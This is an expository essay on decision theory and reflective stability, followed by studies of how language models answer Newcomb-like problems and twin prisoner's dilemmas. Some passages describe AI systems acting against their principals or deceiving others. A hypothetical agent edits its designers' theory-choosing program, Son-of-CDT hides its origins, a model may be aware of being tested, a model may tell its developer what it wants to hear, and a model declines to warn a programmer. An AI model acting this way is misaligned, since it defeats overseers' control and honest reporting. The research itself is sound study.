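A CDT agent cannot imitate Son-of-CDT without changing its code. It could plan at noon to do so, but when the late game came, it would recalculate and take both boxes. The proof works because a UDT agent judges its choices from a fixed point of view. Son-of-CDT also does this, from its point of view at noon, so a similar argument seems to show that it would keep its own rule too.

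The fairness assumption is essential. If someone paid agents to abandon UDT, a UDT agent would have a good reason to do so. Demski and colleagues think any theorem of this kind needs a similar assumption, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying the same.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because the agent in it settles its whole policy in one calculation and so never has to trust its later self. No powerful agent could work out every response in advance. They want results about an agent that cannot predict exactly what its later self will do but can still trust it on general grounds.

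An earlier version of UDT comes closer to this by choosing each response separately, still using the agent's original probabilities, but it can settle on a worse combination of responses. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second attempt, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will probably press red on the other attempt, red looks better on this one, although green both times would be best. An agent in this position would want to rewrite itself to choose a whole policy at once.

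Demski and colleagues prove that this version of UDT also has no reason to rewrite itself if it never faces such traps. They then replace part of that assumption with more detailed ones: each rewrite can change only one response, the agent knows that it will follow UDT later, and it expects its later choice to be at least as valuable as whichever option turns out to be best. They compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A real agent would often be less sure of itself, and might then see some advantage in rewriting itself.

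It is also hard to choose which point of view the agent should hold fixed. UDT relies on the agent's original probabilities, and an agent with limited computing power may begin with very poor ones. Such an agent needs to benefit from later thought without losing the advantages of updatelessness. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent can lose $10 or gain $100, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

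If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and agree to pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If she instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, it should ignore the tosses and pay. So an updateless agent uses new evidence when the predictor takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own further thinking similarly, but do not yet have a satisfactory theory of how it could.

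Dai has pointed out that the answer may affect how agents bargain. An agent that fixes its policy too soon may choose a terrible one, but if it thinks for too long, it may work out what its rivals have committed to and feel bound to give way. Several developers might each want their system to commit first, and so give it less time to think than would otherwise be wise.

### Several stable rules

Discussing whether an AI system would repair its own decision theory, Yudkowsky remarked that "there are multiple fixpoints in decision theory", where a fixpoint is a rule whose followers would choose to install that same rule. He said that CDT develops into a weirder system, Son-of-CDT, and not into FDT. He compared this with final goals, where an AI system that improves itself will not necessarily acquire whatever its designers left out.

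Reflective stability therefore rules out plain CDT, and EDT with ordinary updating, but it does not lead every agent to the same theory. Suppose one agent begins with CDT and another with EDT, and both rewrite themselves at noon. They may then behave alike towards every predictor who scans them in the afternoon. They will still disagree about the closed box of a predictor who scanned them before noon, and more intelligence would not remove the disagreement, because each has already calculated correctly by its own standard.

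The replacement also depends on what the agent expects to face. If a CDT agent expected someone to reward followers of alphabetical decision theory generously enough, it would install that theory. If it expected no predictors or copies, it might see no reason to change. Even an agent with a good reason to change could keep CDT because it had no access to its own code.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider instability a serious objection to CDT because they think the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. They compare the idea of a correct theory that doesn't endorse itself to hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones, in case learning the correct theory makes them do worse.

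Defenders of CDT can accept that agents should rewrite themselves but deny that this counts against the theory. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But on his account, committing turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision, so her only real choice was whether to commit, and CDT gave her good advice about that.

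Meacham examines a principle that would support this defence more generally. Under this principle, if a theory has bad results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the fault lies in their inability and not in the theory. Meacham argues that we should reject the principle, which would not fully protect CDT anyway, given his case of the prediction made before birth. Either way, an agent that has turned itself into an automaton no longer chooses by CDT, so CDT has failed the test of retention.

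### Whether Son-of-CDT remains exploitable

If Son-of-CDT did almost as well as FDT in practice, it might not matter much which one an agent became. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Michael Cohen argued about this in 2018. Cohen was more than 99 per cent confident that things would go well if people built a superintelligent CDT agent whose goals matched theirs. He understood that it would soon stop following CDT, but he trusted whatever it chose to become.

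Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player follows a logical decision theory, such as FDT or UDT, and predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent proposing the split treats this policy as a fact about the world. It can offer $9.99 and keep one cent, or offer less and get nothing, so it offers $9.99.

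Cohen asked whether the CDT agent could replace itself with something less exploitable before any such rival appeared. Yudkowsky thought it could not. The agent predicts that the rival will demand $9.99 from any successor it builds, and calculates that its choice of successor does not affect this demand. A successor that offered $5 would get nothing and one that offered $9.99 would get a cent, so the agent builds the second, and on this view every later generation has the same weakness.

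The argument has the same structure as retro blackmail, and it depends on how the rival sets its policy. If the rival decides what to demand only after reading the successor's code, a CDT agent can see that building a stubborn successor will cause the rival to accept less, so son-of-CDT would bargain well. Son-of-CDT remains exploitable only if the rival's demand depends on the original CDT agent in a way that the rewrite cannot causally affect, for example if the rival examined the original code or reached its policy by reasoning about CDT agents in general.

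Cohen objected that the rival would need to know which agents counted as descendants of CDT. It could not penalise every agent created after the first CDT agent, because some human has presumably already followed CDT, and almost every future agent would qualify. He asked whether an AI system that followed a logical decision theory would also receive only one cent if its human designer had an ancestor who followed CDT. If the rival treated even one possible successor fairly, a CDT agent would want to build that successor. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a specific algorithm, at least as well defined as CDT itself, and that CDT agents would tend to build it.

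Another commenter noted that the rival must also know the successor's history. Son-of-CDT would have good reason to hide its origins or convince the rival that it had always followed a logical decision theory. If the rival was unsure enough, demanding $9.99 might cost it more in failed bargains than it gained.

Dai had earlier described a more violent version of the threat. An alien AI could modify itself so that, if it ever met an AI descended from CDT, it would start a war unless the other AI handed over 99 per cent of its resources. When asked why the alien could not threaten a UDT system in the same way, Dai answered that a CDT system would certainly give in, whereas a UDT system would consider how its response had affected the alien's decision to make the threat. He was less certain what the UDT system would do, because nobody had fully specified UDT.

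The same critic doubted that the alien could learn which code the CDT system had started with. If the two used secure hardware to prove what code they were running, the CDT system would know about the inspection beforehand and could rewrite itself in time. Dai suggested that a sufficiently powerful alien might deduce the laws of physics and simulate the universe up to when people built the system. Others replied that physical randomness could make this impossible, and that a simulation would not tell the alien which part of the universe it was in. Dai accepted that the threat assumes superintelligent systems can infer each other's origins, which he found quite plausible but by no means certain.

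Firm demands can also work against a UDT agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game, due to Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human knows that the agent can predict him perfectly, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so its superior ability to predict leaves it with $1 and the human with $9. The advantage in these games seems to go to whoever commits without first responding to the other side, and that may not always be the follower of a logical decision theory.

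Cohen's other reply was that the first superintelligent system would make sure no rival arose. If it could do that, it would gain nothing more from another decision theory. He admitted that relying on this point would concede a good deal of Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky allowed that people might safely use CDT in a system with a limited task, provided that it was not generally superintelligent, could not freely rewrite itself, and considered only matters fairly close to it in space, time and probability. The disagreement therefore matters most for a system that expects to meet others of comparable power, such as one that might encounter Dai's aliens.

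### The difficulty of trusting a successor

An agent needs some reason to trust a successor before installing it. Early research on this problem considered agents that act only when they can prove that an act meets some standard, such as safety. Such an agent has difficulty even if it only wants to build a copy of itself.

Suppose it proves things in a formal system *S*, and the copy will also act only on proofs in *S*. The agent cannot foresee everything the copy will do, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the copy proves to be safe really is safe. To obtain that, it has to show within *S* that proofs in *S* can be relied on. Löb's theorem prevents this. For any statement *P*,

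if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P

The statement in quotation marks only expresses confidence in *S*, but a consistent *S* can prove it only when it can already prove *P*. Suppose *P* is "0 = 1". If *S* could prove that any proof of "0 = 1" would be reliable, it could also prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor, and so on.

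This obstacle affects agents that insist on proof, whatever their decision theory. If such an agent declines to build a copy of itself, its refusal is not evidence that its decision theory is bad. Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on this. Their agents only need to expect their successors to choose well, but must still form reliable probabilities about their own probabilities. The known methods for doing this without contradiction are far too demanding for any real computer.

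### Changing a theory by argument

All these results assume that an agent changes its decision theory only by using its current theory to score possible successors. People seldom do this. A student who accepts two-boxing may read an argument for one-boxing and be convinced by it without ever calculating whether the change would benefit her. If FDT is correct, an AI system that could do philosophy well might likewise move from CDT to FDT rather than to Son-of-CDT.

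*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers designing a system to choose its own decision theory. Its designers would ask it to work out which theory they would have chosen given more time to think, and then to adopt that theory. They would still have to trust its existing way of making decisions enough to give it the task.

Yudkowsky was sceptical of such plans in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because people do not know what procedure would give the right answer, not because the calculation is too long. Anyone who understood the procedure well enough to program it could probably solve the problem without the machine. Dai was more favourable to the idea, but worried that a system might reason badly. He feared subtle mistakes, such as spending so long simulating a rival that the rival had an incentive to commit to an unfair demand, but did not expect the system to settle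 on CDT or Son-of-CDT.

A system that could rewrite itself might also interfere with this process. Suppose designers give a CDT agent a separate program that studies decision theory and installs whichever theory it concludes is right. At noon, the agent realises that the program is about to install FDT. By CDT's calculation, becoming an FDT agent is much better than remaining a CDT agent, but $1,000 worse than becoming Son-of-CDT, because an FDT agent will leave $1,000 behind in the early game. If the agent can edit the program for less than $1,000, it will, even if the program's argument for FDT is sound.

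## What language models show about capability and decision theory

The agents in the arguments so far follow their decision theories by definition. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no decision theory written into them. Any tendencies in how they answer Newcomb-like problems come from their training text and the answers their developers rewarded. Researchers can check whether more capable models favour a particular theory. If they do, capability and decision theory are correlated, though other combinations may still be possible.

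### Informal surveys

The simplest test is to ask models what they would do. An online post from June 2025, *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, found that every large language model (LLM) its author tried would take one box. Readers pointed out that a single answer is weak evidence. One had asked DeepSeek R1 a different philosophical question twice and received opposite answers.

A similar test in early 2026 asked seven models from different companies, and all of them took one box. The tester then replaced the $1,000,000 in the opaque box with $1,001. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, EDT's formula now gives:

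- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = about $991
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = about $1,010

EDT and FDT therefore recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok calculated nearly the same figures but still took one box, which none of the three theories recommends at that level of accuracy. A model that takes one box may simply have learned that this is the approved answer to a famous puzzle.

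The same tester asked about the smoking lesion, and every model that answered chose to smoke. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, but a follower of EDT who accepts the tickle defence would make the same choices.

### What DTBench measures

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) is a more systematic test. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability, such as working out what CDT would recommend in a given situation, and have correct answers. The other 130 concern attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no agreed answers.

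Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the benchmark's capability questions correctly, making about eight mistakes in 407 questions. Random guessing would get 40 per cent right. A second expert checked every answer, and the benchmark's makers think the highest achievable score is at or close to 100 per cent. Because Claude Fable 5 is already so near that limit, the capability section can no longer distinguish well between the best models.

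This kind of capability is close to intelligence in the narrow sense that makes orthogonality most plausible. A model can work out exactly what CDT recommends without being inclined to do it, so a high score doesn't show which decision theory the model itself is inclined to follow.

The attitude score is the share of answers that match EDT's recommendation. EDT and FDT agree on most of the questions, so a high score could reflect either theory. They disagree on some questions, including a few cases like Parfit's hitchhiker, counterfactual mugging and the termite letter. The benchmark contains very few problems like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT usually deny that their theory forbids smoking in realistic versions.

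Some attitude questions also measure things other than a preference between decision theories. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's training method will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model that doesn't prefer CDT could give the same answer because it thinks the warning is unnecessary.

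### The correlation with capability

In 2026 the benchmark's makers compared models' capabilities with their tendency to reject CDT's answers. They measured capability with DTBench and with TextArena, a general measure that does not focus on decision theory. A correlation coefficient, *r*, is 1 when the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

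| Correlation of rejecting CDT with | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench capability | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena score | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models only) | 0.45 |

For all companies' models together the correlation was about 0.8, and leaving out Anthropic's models reduced it only to 0.78.

The square of *r* gives the share of the variation in attitudes that a straight-line relationship with DTBench capability accounts for. This is about 94 per cent among Anthropic's models but only 30 per cent among OpenAI's, so most of the variation among OpenAI's models has some other source. If a general law pushed every capable system away from CDT, the pattern would presumably be more uniform.

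The correlation with release date makes the Anthropic result harder to interpret. Newer flagship models are more capable, but they also differ in their training text, how their developers rewarded them, and what had been written about decision theory by the time they were trained. Anything that changed steadily from one release to the next would correlate with rejecting CDT almost as well as capability does.

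Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a report on the models' abilities and behaviour, partly avoids this problem by varying how much computation each model could spend thinking before it answered. When models thought more, they answered more capability questions correctly and agreed with EDT more often. Differences in training can't explain a change within a single model, so longer reasoning itself seems to matter, though it may not matter in every case. The benchmark's makers looked for the same effect in the most recent models, but the results were too noisy to be very informative, partly because extra thinking no longer improved capability scores by much.

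### Whether the trend is towards EDT or FDT

The attitude score measures agreement with EDT, but the models may be moving towards FDT. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend.

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Transcripts | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| FDT and EDT agree, against CDT | 90 | the FDT and EDT answer in all 90 |
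| FDT and CDT agree, against EDT | 12 | the FDT answer in 10 |

The twelve cases in the second row are the informative ones. A model that followed EDT should have given the answer EDT recommends in all of them, and Mythos 5 did so in at most two. But twelve transcripts are a small sample, and because no expert had labelled the questions, the classification depends on the model's own account of what FDT recommends.

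In one of these transcripts, Mythos 5 responded to the version of the termite letter about a scandal. It explained why EDT pays, called this managing the news instead of managing outcomes, and refused to pay. It also recognised the problem, identified Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as the source, and noted that the expected answer was "no". Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

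The evidence from Opus 4.7 is less favourable to FDT. After excluding questions that measure other things, one of the benchmark's makers found 17 on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so Opus 4.7 departed from both theories there. On one of the 13, which resembles the smoking lesion, it chose the equivalent of not smoking. Only two of the 17 were cases where FDT differs from EDT because FDT doesn't update on observations.

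When asked directly, recent models usually name FDT or UDT as the better theory. In the study of Kimi described below, researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory 100 times each, and both chose FDT every time. Yet in someone else's informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and switched to one box only when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. FDT recommends taking one box regardless of that consensus. The theory a model names doesn't reliably predict even its answer to a particular case.

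### Why more capable models might reject CDT

One possibility is that the arguments against CDT are good and better reasoners are more likely to appreciate them. The results on thinking time give this some support. A less interesting possibility is that all models have the same bias towards EDT, and stronger ones are just better at working out which answer EDT favours.

The benchmark paper tested the second version by grouping capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. If capability only helped models to identify EDT's answer, then among models that know what both EDT and CDT recommend in a scenario, the more capable ones should be no more likely to choose EDT's answer. They were more likely to choose it. Something besides a better grasp of the particular scenario must be involved, although the test does not show whether it is good reasoning or some other feature of stronger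 models.

Training text is an obvious possible explanation. Much of the online writing about Newcomb's problem comes from LessWrong, the forum where Wei Dai and others developed UDT. In a 2013 survey, its users favoured one box over two by about nine to one. Several commenters suspected that Anthropic's models had learned more from this forum, or from text it had influenced. A stronger model might also recall the forum's arguments better, and longer thinking would give it more chances to do so. Mythos 5 recognised the termite letter, which shows that such recall happens, but not how often it decides the answer.

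Deference to philosophers should instead push a model towards CDT, since more professional philosophers favour taking two boxes than taking one. Fable 5's change of answer suggests that this deference can hide a preference for one box. Another possibility is that Claude says what it predicts Anthropic would like to hear. Telling a model to ignore philosophers does not test this, because the model may still try to please its developer.

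Companies may also copy one another's models indirectly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The new model can pick up the other's opinions along with its skills. If several companies trained on Claude's answers, their models' answers would not be independent evidence against CDT, and leaving Claude out of the calculation would not remove its influence.

Some evidence suggests that models share philosophical opinions more generally. Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which records professional philosophers' positions on major questions. The models often agreed with each other where philosophers disagree. They are unlikely to have all solved so many disputed problems independently, so shared training is probably part of the explanation,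 though decision theory could be an exception.

Finally, developers increasingly train models in situations that involve other models, which might teach them to cooperate with their copies. One commenter thought this was the most likely cause of the trend. But the effect of this training depends on how the developer calculates the reward, and the most familiar method favours CDT.

### Training a model towards CDT

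*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an August 2026 experiment that tested this by comparing a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In RL, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely.

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a game against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two vendors at a fair decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. In another, the players write haikus, and the scoring depends on whether each mentions a river. The prompts did not contain words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the structure. In the basic version, the payoffs to the first player are:

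| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | −1 |
| Defect | +2 | 0 |

Training proceeded as follows:

1. Kimi answered the same prompt 16 times.
2. Each answer received a grade, equal to the average number of points it would earn against the other 15.
3. The training method subtracted the group's average grade from each answer's grade.
4. It made answers with a positive result more likely in future, and answers with a negative result less likely.

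Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, while a defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors:

- Cooperate: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) ÷ 15 = 0.47
- Defect: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.60
- Group average: (12 × 0.47 + 4 × 1.60) ÷ 16 = 0.75

The grade for cooperating is 0.28 below the average and the grade for defecting is 0.85 above it, so training makes defection more likely. With these payoffs and 16 answers, the grade for defecting is about 1.13 higher than the grade for cooperating, however many of each there are. Training stops favoring defection only when all 16 answers are the same.

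The group's average reward equals the share of answers that cooperate, so it falls as training makes defection more common. Some readers thought the method was broken, but others replied that standard reinforcement learning is supposed to work this way. It improves each answer on the assumption that the other answers stay as they are, which is also how a CDT agent evaluates an act in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The trained model would do better than the original against any fixed opponent, but it does worse against itself than the original did against itself.

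A commenter showed that the same thing would happen in Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the model's probability of taking one box, and let *x* be 1 if it takes one box on a particular attempt and 0 if it takes both. Suppose the reward is

10*p* − *x*

The first term represents a predictor who fills the opaque box more often for models that tend to take one box. All attempts in a group come from the same model and share the same *p*, so those that take both boxes earn 1 more than the rest, and training lowers *p*. A model that always took one box would earn 9 each time, but training leads it towards 0. The theoretical basis is a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that, with enough exploration, one family of reinforcement learners can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT in such settings.

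### What the training changed

By the end of training, Kimi had gone from holding its price in the vendors' game to cutting it sharply. More surprisingly, it also became 3.4 times as likely, over 1,000 samples, to name CDT as the correct decision theory. When it favored another theory before training, it usually chose FDT, UDT or a similar proposal, and less often EDT.

On DTBench's attitude questions, the model changed 24 answers from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and changed 2 the other way. One other answer had matched neither theory and changed to CDT. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, 7 involved predictors, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games where cooperating is worthwhile only if others cooperate too), and 3 were abstract. So the model had learned something more general than how to play the training games.

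On balance, only about 32 per cent of the answers that had agreed only with EDT moved to CDT, and most of the rest did not change. The effect also depended on how the question was worded. Before training, Kimi never called cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational, and afterwards it did so 18 times out of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered "no" all 20 times both before and after training. In its reasoning, it came to accept the forum's view that cooperation is rational. A person with a settled belief in CDT would be unlikely to give both answers.

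Defecting in the training games is also not proof of causal reasoning. An EDT agent that knew exactly how likely it was to cooperate would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice, and so would defect. Even an agent that considered every probability of cooperating equally likely should defect under EDT. After cooperating, it would give its copy a two-thirds chance of cooperating, and after defecting, a one-third chance:

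- Cooperate: ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = ⅓
- Defect: ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 0 = ⅔

Some of the prompts raised the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 10. In those games, two copies that could randomise independently would do best if each cooperated 9 times in 16, averaging about 2.5 points each instead of the 1 they would get by always cooperating. An agent choosing the best policy for all its copies would therefore defect fairly often, but not every time, since they would then earn nothing.

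For orthogonality, it matters whether Kimi remained equally capable. After training, it answered just under 90 per cent of DTBench's capability questions correctly, so it could still usually work out what the theories recommend. But the paper reports no matching score from before training, and no results on general tests of ability from either time, so the experiment cannot show that Kimi's capability stayed constant while its attitudes changed.

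The result still supports decision-theoretic orthogonality over a limited range. A model that performs well above chance can move some distance towards CDT after only 70 training steps, so the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT is not inevitable at that level. The experiment does not show that developers could turn Kimi into a consistent CDT agent, or that the same training would work on a much more capable model. It also does not show whether such a model would keep CDT if it could rewrite itself.

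### Why the trend and the experiment point in different directions

DTBench shows that newer models favour CDT less, even though AI companies use a great deal of standard reinforcement learning, which may favour CDT. One of the benchmark's developers took this as evidence that companies are not yet doing much training of the relevant kind. Most training tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem, do not reward a model according to what its copies do, so they put little pressure on it towards either theory. The Kimi researchers likewise expect the pressure to be weaker and noisier in realistic training than in their games.

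Developers can also reverse the pressure to defect by rewarding a team for its total score. In the basic game, two cooperators earn 2 points between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 1, and two defectors earn nothing, so training on the total would favour cooperation. Companies that want many copies of a model to work together on one task have a commercial reason to train them this way.

Readers of the Kimi study disagreed about what decision theory such training would produce. One expected companies to want something like Son-of-CDT, which cooperates where the developer benefits and need not take account of correlations with distant strangers. Another thought a model would more likely generalise to EDT, FDT or UDT, because it already associates those theories with cooperating with copies. Either way, the developer's choice of reward would influence the model's decision theory without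 necessarily making the model more or less intelligent.

### What models do in games

Most of the evidence so far concerns what models say about decision problems, but Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten decisions for each score. In a baseline condition that did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

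| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defected at 0 per cent, always cooperated at 100 per cent |
| GPT 5.4 mini | always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, never at 100 |
| GPT-4o | mixed its choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

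The six models in the first row behaved roughly as EDT recommends. Many of them treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. If that probability is *b*, then in the basic game from the Kimi experiment, a player who is considering a switch from defection to cooperation expects

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1

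In this model, staying with defection is worth 0 because the other player stays with it too, so cooperation is better when *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their own game. The six language models began to cooperate every time only at higher scores, between 60 and 80 per cent. When the researchers let models reason for longer, their choices came closer to the formula.

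Cooperation could also come from a general wish to be nice. To check, Kundu and colleagues had another model search the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The players gave weight to their own scores throughout but mostly showed no concern for the total score. As similarity rose, they more often argued that similar players will choose alike, doing so in up to 96 per cent of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence.

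These results don't establish that cooperation changes with capability. The nine models include several smaller, cheaper ones, and the experiment did not compare cooperation with a measure of general ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also hard to classify, because it cooperated with a fairly similar player but defected against an identical one, which none of the theories recommends. When the researchers named the test that had supposedly produced the similarity score, the model began to cooperate more as similarity rose.

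Other changes had less effect than they should have. The researchers told five of the models that the similarity score came from one of ten sources, ranging from answers to Newcomb-like problems to random coin tosses. Matching coin tosses are no evidence that two players will choose alike, so an EDT agent should ignore a score based on them. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly did so, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when that score was 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude responded to coin-toss scores much as they did to meaningful ones. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some games where they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When models appear to follow EDT in response to a meaningful score, they may therefore be reacting partly to the word "similarity".

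## How many theories remain, and how to count them

Neither the arguments nor the evidence from language models picks out one decision theory for capable agents. The table applies the earlier tests to eight candidates. "Fail" means a follower of the theory would take the loss or rewrite itself. It does not mean the theory is wrong, since its defenders may accept both results. The blocking policy in the last row is Thornley's rule of never choosing an option worse than one already refused.

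| Theory | Ordinary money pumps | Losses arranged by a predictor | Reflective stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CDT | Pass: complete, transitive rankings | Fail: buys a box in the adversarial offer | Fail: becomes Son-of-CDT |
| CDT with ratifiability | Pass: matches plain CDT where nobody predicts | Disputed: forbids every option in the adversarial offer | Fail: would bind itself before a prediction |
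| Son-of-CDT | Pass: complete, transitive rankings | Disputed: earlier predictions may still expose it | Pass: keeps its original starting time |
| EDT that updates | Pass: complete, transitive rankings | Fail: pays on the termite letter | Fail: would bind itself before learning more |
| Updateless EDT | Pass: complete, transitive rankings | Pass: refuses the boxes and the letter | Pass: in fair problems |
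| FDT/UDT | Pass: complete, transitive rankings | Pass: if it knows what depends on its procedure | Pass: in fair problems, if it chooses whole policies |
| Risk-weighted utility with resolute choice | Disputed: safe while it keeps to its plan | Disputed: depends on its reading of "if" | Disputed: no settled result |
| Incomplete preferences with the blocking policy | Pass: avoids the known pumps | Disputed: depends on its reading of "if" | Disputed: some expect the gaps to close |

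Only updateless EDT and FDT/UDT pass every test, and both do so only under certain conditions. The theories in the last two rows can be combined with the others, since an agent could weight risk as Buchak proposes, or have gaps in its preferences, and still work out its probabilities as CDT, EDT or FDT does. There are three kinds of dependence, and an agent may or may not update, weight risk, or have complete preferences. If all these options could be combined freely, they would give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 theories. Some of these may be incoherent, and others may recommend the same acts, so the number means little until we decide what makes two theories different.

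### Three ways to tell theories apart

Counting theories by their stated criteria produces a long list. Updateless EDT and FDT count as different theories because the first treats a policy as evidence and the second treats it as an intervention. Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory tells an agent to act as it would have bound itself to act. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, this seems to recommend the same acts as FDT if both use the same account of counterfactuals. The essay itself proposes a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, which leads to the same acts but doesn't claim that they are rational. An observer who saw only agents' actions would have trouble telling these three apart.

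Conversely, one name can cover two patterns of behaviour. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between a program and its exact copy. A random draw makes one the guard and the other the inmate, and each learns its role before choosing.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

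Under the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published, the guard considers what its procedure returns for the input "guard". The inmate's act depends on what the procedure returns for "inmate", and a procedure can return different answers for different inputs. The guard therefore treats the inmate's act as fixed, and defects because that pays more either way. The inmate reasons similarly, and they average −0.5. An agent that chose one policy for both roles would compare the averages before learning its role:

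- Cooperate in both roles: (3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5
- Cooperate in one role only: 0.5
- Defect in both roles: (−1 + 0) ÷ 2 = −0.5

It would cooperate. An agent that followed the published formula and knew this game was coming would want to become one that chooses whole policies. In a footnote that a reader pointed out, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that does choose policies, and this version solves the problem. They left it out for simplicity because, as far as they could tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

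Counting theories by their behaviour in all possible problems would separate these two versions of FDT, but it is much less clear that it would separate FDT from updateless EDT. The smoking lesion might separate them, unless the tickle defence succeeds. One of DTBench's makers knows of no example where the two theories very clearly disagree, and says that in the doubtful examples it is unclear what FDT recommends. Updateless EDT and FDT agree on at least 15 of the 17 questions where Cooper found that Opus 4.7 departed from EDT. One of the remaining two was unclear, and the other separated EDT from FDT only because it mentioned EDT by name. We cannot say whether two theories agree in all possible problems while one of them lacks a full definition.

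A third method compares theories only on the problems an agent is likely to face. Where nobody predicts or copies the agent, CDT, EDT and FDT count as one theory. Son-of-CDT and FDT count as one if nobody examined the agent before its rewrite. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* argues that this is the normal human situation, because nobody has predicted people's earlier selves accurately enough for the difference to matter. An AI system whose developers still have its original code may be in a different situation. Copies of one system working in different roles might also often face something like the guard and inmate's game. This method is the most useful for predicting what a capable agent will do, but the number of theories it gives depends on the environment.

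### The choice of prior

Even the updateless theories leave many problems open. Dai (2023) wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. He thought its main lesson might be that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised, since philosophers now faced many major open problems instead of one. Several of these concern choices an agent must make before it can apply the theory.

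One is the prior, the probabilities the agent uses to judge its policies. In counterfactual mugging, heads and tails usually have equal weight, and *Another attempt to explain UDT* notes that this is an assumption of the problem. Without that assumption, two updateless agents can disagree.

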